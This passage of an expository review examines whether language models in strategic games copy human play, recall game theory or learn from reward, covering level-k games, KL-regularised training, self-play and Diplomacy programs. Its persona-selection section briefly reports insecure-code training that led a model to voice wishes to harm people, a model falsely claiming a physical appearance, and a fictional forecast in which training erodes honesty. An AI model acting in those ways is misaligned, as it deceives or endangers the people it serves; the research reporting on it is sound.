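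The answer format may also have lowered the scores. The model had to reply with just the probabilities in a fixed computer format, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid reply only 8% of the time. A person who had to answer without writing out any working would also do better on games they remembered.

### What extra training added

Nie and colleagues then trained the model on fresh random games of sizes 2×2 and 3×3 only. One version learned to reproduce the equilibrium that a standard solver had computed. The other was given no equilibria and received a reward of 1 minus its exploitability score. Since every training game was new, the model could not memorise solutions. After training, both versions did much better on larger games.

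The gains are less even than the averages suggest. Three runs of the exploitability training that differed only in random seed reached 58%, 40% and 14% on 5×5 games. Choosing the best of four answers also raises the score of a model that succeeds only sometimes. If every answer to every 5×5 game had a 33% chance of passing, four independent tries would solve 80% of the games. The solver-trained model reached 61%, so it tended to fail repeatedly on the same games.

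Two checks suggest that the trained models had learned something about games in general. When Nie and colleagues reordered a table's rows and columns, or added a constant to every payoff, the models' average scores changed by about 0.05 at most. The researchers also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding actions that a sensible player would never use. The solver-trained models solved 95% of these games but about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. When the researchers filled the added cells with random numbers instead, which changes the game, the run they tested solved 6%.

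The researchers had expected exploitability training to cope better with new kinds of payoffs, because a small change in payoffs changes exploitability only slightly but can change a solver's answer abruptly. But on 8×8 games with normally distributed payoffs, the solver-trained models averaged 49%, while the exploitability-trained models averaged 36% and varied far more between runs.

Neither method gave the model a co-player. One version learned to copy a solver, and the other was graded on the strategies it proposed for both players. Nie and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of self-play, in which a single answer is scored once from each player's side, because they proved that it teaches nothing. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the two rewards cancel out. Self-play between separate copies does not have this problem. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to approximate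 an equilibrium in small games from brief training, without adapting to another player, and that pretraining and the developer's own training had not already taught this model to do so in the required format.

### What recall does to estimates of depth

Recall also distorts estimates of how many steps a model reasons. Researchers often infer this by finding the k at which the level-k formula for the two-thirds game, 50 × (2/3)^k, equals the model's guess. Suppose a model recalls the printed equilibrium, 0, in 30% of its answers and otherwise guesses 33.3 like a level-1 player. Its average guess is 23.3, which converts to k = 1.9. The estimate is almost two steps, although the model never reasoned that far.

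The whole distribution of guesses does not always distinguish recalled theory from imitation of players, because the level-1 and level-2 guesses, 33 and 22, are also published. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chose exactly 22 or 33 unusually often in one of their set-ups. After reading a sample of its explanations, they suspected that the prompt had led it to draw on game-theory material. People's guesses also cluster near those numbers, so the model could have been copying either players or theorists.

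Prompt wording matters too. Claude Sonnet 3.7 guessed 0 in 2% of trials when Trencsenyi and colleagues only described a two-player version of the game, and in 52% when they also told it to consider what kind of situation this was, what kind of person it was and what such a person should do. Those questions could have helped the model recognise the game, but they could also have led it to reason more.

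Some experimenters try to keep models from recognising a game by disguising it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) presents the dilemma as a choice between blue and yellow and never mentions prisoners. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaces the names Rock, Paper and Scissors. A model can still recognise the payoffs. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new two-player games.

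### Games in which every level has its own answer

Even a game that nobody has written about may be useless for measuring depth of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that several depths can lead to the same action, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This can also happen when two players divide ten items and get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If a level-0 player claims 7, a level-1 player claims the remaining 3, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of 3, claims 7. An experimenter who sees a claim of 7 cannot tell level 0 from level 2.

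Zhang and Sarkar therefore require that no two levels up to some maximum K choose the same action:

action(j) ≠ action(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K.

Their main new game adapts the 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Five players sit in a ring and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player receives the number they picked, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's number, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to pick 20, so they pick 17 and expect to receive 27. By the same reasoning, a level-2 player picks 14 and a level-3 player picks 11.

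At level 4 the pattern breaks. Against neighbours who pick 11, going 3 lower pays 8 + 10 = 18, picking 20 pays 20, and picking 18 pays 18 + 3 = 21. The sequence from level 0 to level 9 is

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

and level 10 returns to 20. A model that noticed the first few steps and kept subtracting 3 would answer 8 at level 4, which matches no level. Zhang and Sarkar also changed the payoffs of three existing games so that each level has its own action: the two-player 11–20 game, an auction in which everybody pays their bid, and a game in which two players each demand part of a prize.

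They tested four models in two conditions. In the first, the prompt described the co-players' level, in words up to level 3 and by number from level 4. In the second, the model had to infer the level and could look up 30 of the co-player's past moves. Those moves were quantal responses, so they scattered around the level's exact action. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first condition and in the second when the moves had little noise (λ = 10).

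| Model | 11–20, modified | Auction | Demand game | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the prompt described the co-player's level, three of the four models answered correctly at least 71% of the time in every game, including the ring. From level 5 onwards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one step short, though the steps it did take were correct. These results count against the simplest recall view, since nobody had published the ring game's answers. The models may still have learned the method of level-k reasoning from written theory, and for co-players at level 4 and above, the prompt explained that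 method. The condition therefore shows that models can follow a given depth of reasoning, but gives little evidence of the depth they would choose unprompted.

The scoring probably explains part of the collapse in the other condition, which looks like a failure to learn from a co-player's behaviour. Zhang and Sarkar counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to the exact action for the co-player's level, but the past moves contained noise. In the demand game, when the two demands add up to more than the prize of 20, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher earns nothing. A level-1 co-player should demand 19, so the answer scored as correct is 18. But at the noise level in the table, such a co-player demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually asks for less. Demanding 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5 and counts as wrong.

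The auction has the same flaw on a smaller scale. Against a level-1 bidder with this much noise, the best bid is 3, but the scored answer is 2. The models' auction bids were within one level of the scored answer in 77.5% to 89.5% of trials. In the modified 11–20 game, the noise hardly matters because a level-1 co-player picks its main number about 96% of the time, and the models scored 80% or more. Players who best-respond to the moves they have seen, as in fictitious play, would produce roughly this pattern. Rescoring each answer in Zhang and Sarkar's data against the 30 moves the model saw would test this directly.

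### People have read the textbooks too

A defender of the imitation view can reply that human players read game theory too. Trencsenyi and colleagues compare 168 first-year students with 130 professionals recruited at economics and psychology conferences. Each participant played the two-thirds game once against a single co-player. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower guess, so 0 never loses. For example, if the guesses are 30 and 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30. Among the students, 11.9% chose 0 and the average guess was 34.7. Among the professionals, 37.7% chose 0 and the average guess was 21.7.

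The two groups probably differ in more than their reading, but the gap suggests that familiarity with theory changes how people play. A model that answers 0 could therefore be matching people who know the field, which makes it harder to treat human play as a single standard. Economists who want inexperienced participants can recruit first-year students, but no widely trained model is new to game theory. However, more than 60% of the professionals failed to choose 0 in a game where that choice cannot lose, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would not resemble them either.

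Whether a reader can use the idea in a different game matters more. Someone who understands why the lower guess wins should still see that 100 is the safest choice when the allowed range is 100 to 200. When Trencsenyi and colleagues changed the range in this way, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave fewer valid guesses than the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, which they attribute to the larger model fitting its training text too closely. They assumed that people would cope with the new range and did not test them on it. If the professionals lost their advantage over the students in an unfamiliar game of equal difficulty, that would mean people also recite the answer to a famous game.

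## The case that reinforcement learning replaces imitation

Imitation and recall both depend on the text a model learned from. After pretraining, however, developers also reward a model for the results of its own answers, and the answer with the highest reward may be one that people seldom write. Copied play would then be only a starting point. Reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the answers that are rewarded, and with enough of it, how common an answer was in the training text stops mattering.

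This view holds both that reward training moves a model away from human play and that it moves the model towards best responses and eventually equilibrium. Depending on what developers reward, a model could move away from human play without getting closer to equilibrium.

### Three sources of reward

Developers can reward a model for pleasing raters, for completing tasks that a program can check, or for its payoffs in play against co-players.

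Raters judge how a reply reads rather than whether it wins, so they may prefer replies that sound fair. That would encourage cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting always scores higher. Developers use the same methods deliberately to give models traits and values, a practice called character training. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes the practice as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a model cooperates because its developers intended it to.

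Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards a model for being correct rather than for imitating people. These tasks involve no co-player, but finding a best response is a calculation, and a model can practise calculating on problems unrelated to games. For example, in a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, if a large group's average is going to be 36, the best guess is about 24. A model that has solved many arithmetic problems can work that out.

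Such practice doesn't teach the model that the average guess will be about 36. The model needs a forecast of what its co-players will do, and the likeliest source is pretraining. If it has learned how students guess, it will best-respond to students. If it relies on the textbook assumption that everybody is rational, it will reason correctly to 0, which would have lost in the first round of Nagel's experiment. In the terms of the behavioral models, task training should raise a model's precision without necessarily correcting its beliefs. It can also strengthen recall of the textbook answer, because "find the equilibrium of this game" is an exercise with a checkable answer. Nie and colleagues used a reward of this kind, based on exploitability.

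Training meets the conditions of the theory of learning in games only when its payoffs come from play against co-players. Even then, what the model learns depends on the co-players. Against a fixed program, it learns a best response to that program, which can be far from equilibrium. For example, it learns always to play Paper against a program that always plays Rock. When the model plays copies of itself, each improvement also changes its opponents, so it faces a different problem in the next round.

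### How much of the copied play survives

The penalty that developers often add for moving far from the starting model makes training a compromise between reward and imitation. For a single decision, the compromise has an exact solution. Let π₀(a) be the pretrained model's probability of action a, π(a) the trained model's probability, and u(a) the expected payoff. Training looks for the probabilities that maximise

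Σ π(a) · u(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log[π(a)/π₀(a)].

The first sum is the average payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is 0 when the two are the same. The number β sets the weight of the penalty on this divergence.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every action, so

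u(a) − β · log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β = the same number for every a.

Solving for π(a), and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp[u(a)/β] / Σ π₀(b) · exp[u(b)/β].

The trained probability is proportional to the pretrained probability times an exponential bonus for payoff.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose that the pretrained model cooperates 40% of the time and that its co-player does too, and keeps doing so. Cooperating pays 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average. Defecting pays 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is 1.4 more. The odds of cooperating after training are therefore

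(0.4/0.6) · exp(−1.4/β).

At β = 10, the model still cooperates about 37% of the time. At β = 1, it cooperates 14% of the time, and at β = 0.1, less than one time in a million. At β = 1, cooperating 14% of the time scores higher after the penalty than either staying at 40% cooperation or always defecting. Staying at 40% earns 2.04 with no penalty. Always defecting earns 2.6, or 2.09 after a penalty of 0.51. Cooperating 14% of the time earns 2.40, or 2.24 after a penalty of 0.16.

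If the co-player goes through the same training, it also cooperates less. This makes defecting against it less profitable, because the advantage of defecting is 1 + q when the co-player cooperates with probability q. At β = 1, the two models settle where the formula returns the same q that is put into it, at about 17%. That is slightly more cooperation than against the co-player that never changed, but both rates are still well above the equilibrium rate of zero.

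The formula also shows why reward training need not favour equilibrium. Suppose raters score the replies instead, and give cooperative ones 1 point more whatever the co-player does. At β = 1, the same model would then cooperate 64% of the time.

If the pretrained model had no preference between actions, the formula would reduce to logit quantal response with a precision of 1/β. Finding that quantal response fits a model's choices therefore doesn't show that the model copied noisy people, because reward training with a penalty would produce the same pattern. When payoffs are equal, a bias towards the actions people favour would point to imitation.

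Actual training can stop long before it reaches the optimum, and the penalty applies to the wording of the whole reply, not only to the choice of action. Some methods measure the penalty from the previous version of the model instead of the original, which weakens the penalty with every round. Against the co-player who keeps cooperating 40% of the time, ten rounds at β = 10, updating the starting point each time, have the same effect as one round at β = 1.

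### Fine-tuning methods called self-play

Reports on language models often mention self-play, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that several self-play methods are mathematically a form of imitation learning. The name is misleading because it suggests training that could lead to equilibrium.

The main example is SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), a method from 2024. It starts with a dataset of requests and good replies, which people may have written. In each round, the current model writes its own replies to the same requests. Training makes the dataset's replies more likely and the model's own replies less likely, and the updated model writes the replies for the next round. The self-play is a contest between the model and its previous version over which writes more like the dataset.

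Li and colleagues describe this as a game between two players. A scorer gives each reply a score r and tries to make the dataset's replies outscore the model's, while the model tries to write replies that score well. In its simplest form, the game is

max over r, min over the model: (average r of the dataset's replies) − (average r of the model's replies),

with an extra term that limits the size of the scores. At the equilibrium of this game the scorer cannot separate the two sets of replies, because the model has matched the dataset. Suppose that the replies in the dataset cooperate in 40% of prisoner's dilemmas and the current model cooperates in 14%. Cooperation is then a sign that a reply came from the dataset, so it scores higher, and training raises it until it reaches 40%. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma play no part.

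The model's update in each round has the same form as the compromise formula. The new probability is proportional to the previous round's probability times exp(r/β). But the reward disappears once the model writes like the dataset. If the model already plays better than the people in the dataset, this training makes it worse. Li and colleagues see a related problem in ordinary use, where some of the dataset's replies are no better than the model's own and so give a misleading signal.

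Other methods replace the dataset with a judge, usually another language model, that compares the model's replies. Li and colleagues fit three of these (iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO) into the same framework, with the judge's preferred replies in place of the dataset's. Some methods of this type aim at a Nash equilibrium between two copies of the model. But the payoff in that game is the judge's decision, so at equilibrium neither copy can win more comparisons by changing how it writes. We can't infer from this how the model would bid in an auction, unless the judge rewards good bidding.

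Li and colleagues also prove that training approaches the equilibrium of the scoring game. The proof assumes that the model can match the dataset's writers exactly, and it applies to the average of the versions from all rounds, whereas developers keep the last one. The experiments test a new variant on science questions, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, not on games. Other researchers use "self-play" for training in which models play real games, so whether a model trained by "self-play" has learned from co-players depends on what the reward measured.

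### What happened in Diplomacy

Researchers have tested different mixtures of reward and imitation most directly with programs for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them together. A player can order a unit to support another player's unit. Players make little progress without such help, although only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

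The programs learned human play from records of Diplomacy games and are not language models. This makes imitation and reward easier to compare than in a model trained on general text.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why self-play had worked in chess, Go and poker but not in no-press Diplomacy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge to an equilibrium strategy. In a balanced game, that strategy does not lose on average against any opponent, even if the program has never played a person. When players have to cooperate, there can be many workable conventions, and copies of a program that train together may settle on one that people don't use. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example that programs that learned language only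 by talking to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

DORA, a program from 2021, learned by self-play from a random starting point and became better than people at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it did very well with copies of itself but badly with other players.

Another version of the program began with a network trained on human games, then learned by self-play with no penalty for departing from human play. It did better than DORA against human-like programs, but as training went on, it got worse at predicting people's moves in about 630 games set aside for testing. This is good evidence that reward can replace copied play when nothing holds the model near its starting point. Self-play replaced the human habits with conventions that suited the program's own copies.

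In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied a penalty like the one in the compromise formula while their program planned its moves. At β = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and scored much better. Some departures from the imitation network therefore made the program stronger without making its play less human-like.

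Bakhtin and colleagues then built the penalty into self-play and called the resulting program Diplodocus. On each turn, it simulates all seven players adjusting to one another. As in fictitious play, each simulated player favours actions that would have done well against the others' earlier simulated moves, but the penalty keeps it close to human play. The simulated players have different values of β, so some play much as people do and others mostly pursue their score. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with a very small β, which makes the move an almost optimal response to fairly human play.

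Each game in a 200-game tournament had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. A player's score was the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so the average score was one-seventh, or about 14%. The ranking used Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the co-players and the starting position.

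| Program | How it learned | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger average pull towards human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker average pull | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a network that imitates people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is nearly three times its standard error, while the gap between BRBot and the Diplodocus programs is small enough to be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people. The organiser also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early.

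Programs trained only to imitate people have played worse than those people in chess, Go and Diplomacy. This is a weakness in BRBot's training, because a best response to such an imitator learns to rely on blunders that real players seldom make. It also matters for the imitation view. If a language model plays worse than people, it may have been worse after learning to imitate them, before any later training.

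For language models, these results support the claim that reward from co-players can replace human play, but they weaken the claim that the resulting strategy would be good in general. A model that learned to negotiate only with its copies might do badly with people for the same reason DORA did. Any penalty for departing from human play strong enough to prevent this would also preserve much of that play.

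### Post-training as the choice of a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, falls between the view that models copy people and the view that reinforcement learning replaces that copying. If they are right that post-training selects one of the characters learned in pretraining, reward training changes how a model plays mainly by changing whom it imitates. Anthropic's short summary, *Persona selection model*, describes the Assistant before post-training as pure role-play and holds that this basic picture remains true afterwards.

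The difference from the compromise formula shows up in a small example. Suppose that the pretrained model's 40% cooperation comes from two equally likely characters, a friendly one who cooperates 70% of the time and a hard-nosed one who cooperates 10% of the time. Training on an example of defection makes the hard-nosed character more likely, because that character would have defected more often:

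P(friendly | one defection) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

Cooperation falls to 25%, and to 16% after a second example. It never falls below 10%, the hard-nosed character's own rate of cooperation, whereas the compromise formula has no such floor. A real model has learned many more characters, perhaps including some who always defect, so a floor might be hard to find. The hard-nosed character would also play other games differently, which is easier to test. A model trained only on prisoner's dilemmas should become tougher in salary negotiations too, although nobody rewarded it for that.

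Marks and colleagues rely mostly on such spillovers. In one line of research, training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. They think the model learned to act like the kind of person who would secretly put security holes in code. When the request openly asked for insecure code, the same training didn't have this effect, because writing it was then no sign of bad character. They also point to behavior that no developer would have had a reason to reward, such as when a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

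Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the models. Many patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as flattery are the same before and after post-training, and one that places the Assistant near helpful professionals already exists in base models. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity recognised emotion as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, and that post-training only rearranged what was there. Marks and colleagues warn that reused patterns may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

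There is reason to expect post-training to adapt a character the model already learned rather than build a new agent. Pretraining has already produced a flexible ability to simulate people who pursue goals, and most post-training consists of conversations that a knowledgeable and helpful person could have had. Adapting an existing character is a simpler way to fit those conversations. This argument is weaker for training on games, because a reward for winning thousands of auctions against other models may favor behavior that no character in the training text displayed.

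### Objections to the selection view

Marks and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning can produce skilled players without human examples, since programs have learned chess and Go from random initialization. How often this happens in language models is uncertain. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining text; in another, small pretrained models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Chess puzzles are closer to strategic play, so the study more relevant to games counts against their account. They expect more post-training to teach models more that is new, but they did not have the impression that their account predicted behavior less well in 2025, when post-training increased greatly.

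The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that long reasoning has changed what training strengthens. If a few of a model's chains of reasoning are better than anything a person has written, training rewards those few. The parts of the network that learned to predict human writers contribute least to those chains, so they lose influence to new parts. If this is right, training on checkable tasks would remove human limits from a model's calculations even without a co-player.

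A reader commenting on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* suggests that rewarding good reasoning should strengthen human traits such as diligence, weaken others such as getting distracted or reasoning towards a wanted conclusion, and build new skills for the problem at hand. In games, the mistakes behind level-k and quantal response play would then fade while the character's aims survive. A model could work out exactly how much it would gain by defecting and still cooperate, because the Assistant is a cooperative character. Neither side of the exchange offers an experiment, and the essay is mainly about the values of much more capable systems.

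Reward may also distort the chosen character gradually. A comment on the essay by Marks and colleagues quotes *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which training on long tasks changes what "honest" means to an AI system until convenient falsehoods no longer count as lies. The commenter argues that the distinction between the Assistant and the model breaks down as training makes the model less like a text predictor. A reply compares the result to the forelimbs of mammals, which have a common origin but no longer look alike. If the commenter is right, a model could keep talking like the Assistant while its strategic play stopped resembling anyone's.

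Some learned behaviors don't look like parts of any character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examines how assistants take on traits from characters in stories, and many of the behaviors that transferred were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger.

Marks and colleagues found that post-training had changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts as well as the Assistant's own choices. They wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had the model predict how the message continued. In one version, heads led to a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails led to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, while its base model gave each outcome a probability of about one-half. Nobody has shown this bias in a game, but if it extended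 to co-players, a model might expect them to make the moves that suit it, and even a perfect best response would then be a response to the wrong moves.

Marks and colleagues also consider a "router", a simple mechanism that learns when to use each character. A model trained against many co-players could learn to present a trusting character to cooperators and a suspicious one to defectors. The model would seem to adapt to each co-player, even though neither character had changed how it plays.

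An experiment on games could test the view that post-training only selects a character. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) considers how much of a post-trained model's behavior researchers can understand by examining its base model. For games, researchers could give the base model a transcript in which a character like the Assistant is about to move, and compare its choices with those of the post-trained model. If post-training only selected a character, the two models should play alike. If it taught the model to calculate better, the post-trained model should do better in games that require calculation, however well the transcript describes the character.

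## Do behavioral models predict the play of language models better than equilibrium?

If language models copy human play, the behavioral models that economists fit to people should predict the language models' choices better than equilibrium does. But behavioral models have free parameters and equilibrium has none, so they can fit better just because they are more flexible.

### How to score a theory of play

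A theory of play gives a probability to every action. Researchers usually score it by its average log-likelihood,

score = (1/n) Σ log P(action taken),

where the sum runs over n observed choices. The best possible score is 0, which goes to a theory that was certain of every choice and right. A theory that treats each choice between two actions as a coin toss scores log(0.5), or −0.693.

Suppose that 20 of 100 players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always pays 1 more. Quantal response puts the probability of cooperating at 1/(1 + exp(λ)), which gives these scores:

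| λ | Predicted cooperation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.693 |
| 1 | 27% | −0.513 |
| 1.39 | 20% | −0.500 |
| 5 | 0.7% | −1.007 |
| Without limit (equilibrium) | 0% | minus infinity |

When equilibrium rules out cooperation, a single cooperator gives it the worst possible score. Researchers therefore have to allow for some error when scoring it, and how much they allow affects the result. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) assigns a probability of one in a million to actions that equilibrium rules out, so each such action adds −13.8 to the log-likelihood.

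The table also shows why quantal response has an advantage. Its predictions approach equilibrium as λ grows, so on the data used to fit λ, it can never do worse than equilibrium, even if equilibrium is closer to the truth.

Researchers can avoid this by scoring theories on choices left out of the fitting, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did. Leaving out whole games tests whether a theory carries over to new payoffs, as a theory of play should, whereas leaving out some answers to a prompt only tests whether players keep choosing each action at the same rate. Researchers can also pick a game in which the theories predict changes in different directions, so that no value of λ can make the wrong one fit.

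### The human benchmark

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, made this kind of comparison on human play, with 17 times as many games as the largest earlier meta-analysis. They used 2,416 computer-generated two-player games in which each player had two actions, counting each player's side of a payoff table as a separate game. Each of the 4,673 participants played 20 games, with a new co-player each time and no feedback until the end.

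To find out how much of people's behavior anybody could predict, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to go straight from the payoffs to the share of people who chose each action. The network has no theory of play built into it. They then measured each theory's completeness, the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the theory) / (error of random guessing − error of the network).

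Random guessing scores 0% and the network scores 100%. Errors are squared differences between predicted and actual shares. If 80% of people choose one of two actions, random guessing has an error of 0.09. Equilibrium has an error of 0.04 if it predicts that action and 0.64 if it predicts the other one.

Equilibrium reached 22%, while a model of level-1 players who respond noisily and dislike risk reached 82%. Zhu and colleagues scored all the models on data not used to fit them, so the behavioral model's extra parameters do not explain the gap.

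A game of this type shows how equilibrium can mispredict play. Action A gives the row player 17 if the co-player picks C and 30 if the co-player picks D, while action B gives 34 and 15. The co-player gets 20 from C and 7 from D if the row player picks A, and 2 from either if the row player picks B. If the row player ever picks A, the co-player prefers C, and B is the best response to C. The row player therefore picks B in every equilibrium. But a level-1 player expects C and D equally often, so A gives 23.5 on average and B gives 24.5. With a precision of 0.2, that player picks B only 55% of the time.

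The level-1 player ignores the co-player's payoffs, so most of what anyone can predict about people's first choices in these games comes from their own payoffs alone.

Even for people, no single level of noise fits every game. When Zhu and colleagues fixed the depth of reasoning at level 2 but let the noise vary with the payoffs, completeness rose to 96%. People responded more noisily in games with harder trade-offs or where reaching the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. In a follow-up with 500 new games, people also took longer over the more complex games and felt less sure of their choices.

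Zhu and colleagues left out games whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise, so the 22% does not cover them. No comparable figure exists for language models. Training the network takes choices from thousands of games, but the studies of language models described below used at most 13.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

One of the games missing from that benchmark makes the theories disagree about direction. It resembles the heads-or-tails game described earlier, with Row as the player who wants to match and Column as the player who wants to mismatch. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

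| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column gets 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right. These are equal when p is one-half, so in equilibrium Row plays Top half the time whatever k is. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's advantage from Top is kq − 1, which is 0 when q = 1/k. Raising k, Row's own prize, should therefore change only how often Column plays Left.

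A level-1 Row player expects Column to play Left half the time, so Top's expected payoff exceeds Bottom's by k/2 − 1. With λ = 1, Row plays Top 73% of the time at k = 4 and 95% at k = 8. In quantal response equilibrium, Row also plays Top more than half the time once k exceeds 2.

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran this game with people in 2001, and 96% of those playing Row chose Top at k = 8. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six language models on the same game. The prompt described a single simultaneous choice, listed both players' earnings in dollars and did not mention randomising. Every answer came from a fresh conversation. Foster used k = 2, 4 and 8, base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000, and 12 versions of each prompt that swapped the letters and the order of the actions. The open models answered each version 40 times and the commercial ones 10 times.

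The table gives, in percent, the theories' predictions and the choices the models made when they could reason in writing first. Its level-2 player best-responds exactly.

| Theory or model | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Level 1, λ = 1 | 73 | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| Level 2, no noise | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 66 | 84 | 42 | 33 |
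| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |

As Row, all six models moved towards Top when their own prize rose, contrary to equilibrium, and at k = 8 they were within four percentage points of the human figure. As Column, Gemini and Qwen nearly always played Right, as a level-2 player would, while Gemma and Haiku came close to the equilibrium share at k = 8. Nemotron played Left almost half the time, but only because it chose the first action on the list in 95.5% of its replies.

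Foster describes Gemini's replies as level-1 reasoning when it plays Row and level-2 reasoning when it plays Column. But a level-2 player would make the same choices as Gemini in both roles. A level-1 Column expects Top and Bottom equally often and has no reason to prefer Left or Right, so a level-2 Row still does best with Top.

The Row results also distinguish the behavioral models from each other. In the logit version of quantal response equilibrium, Column anticipates that Row will favour Top and plays Left less often, which makes Top less attractive. If both players have the same precision λ, Row's share of Top at k = 8 peaks at about 85%, near λ = 1.2, and falls towards one-half as λ rises further. People and all six language models play Top more often than that peak. Level-k fits better because its players assume their co-players reason less deeply than they do.

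### Predicting one prize from another

Foster did not fit a behavioral model, but the published shares allow a small test on new payoffs. The choices at k = 4 determine a level-1 Row's precision. With that precision, the log odds of playing Top should triple at k = 8, where Top's advantage is three times as large.

Based on Gemini's 63.9% share at k = 4, the behavioral model predicts 85% at k = 8, and the actual share was 98.9%. For the other five models, it predicts almost exactly 100%, and the actual shares were between 95.0% and 99.7%. Equilibrium predicts 50% for all six, so the behavioral model's predictions are much closer.

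When the models had to answer at once with a single letter, the result was less clear. The three open models were the only ones that Foster tested in this way:

| Model, answering at once | Top, k = 4 | Level-1 prediction for k = 8 | Actual, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.8% | 67% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 87% | 65.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 54.2% | 62% | 55.4% |

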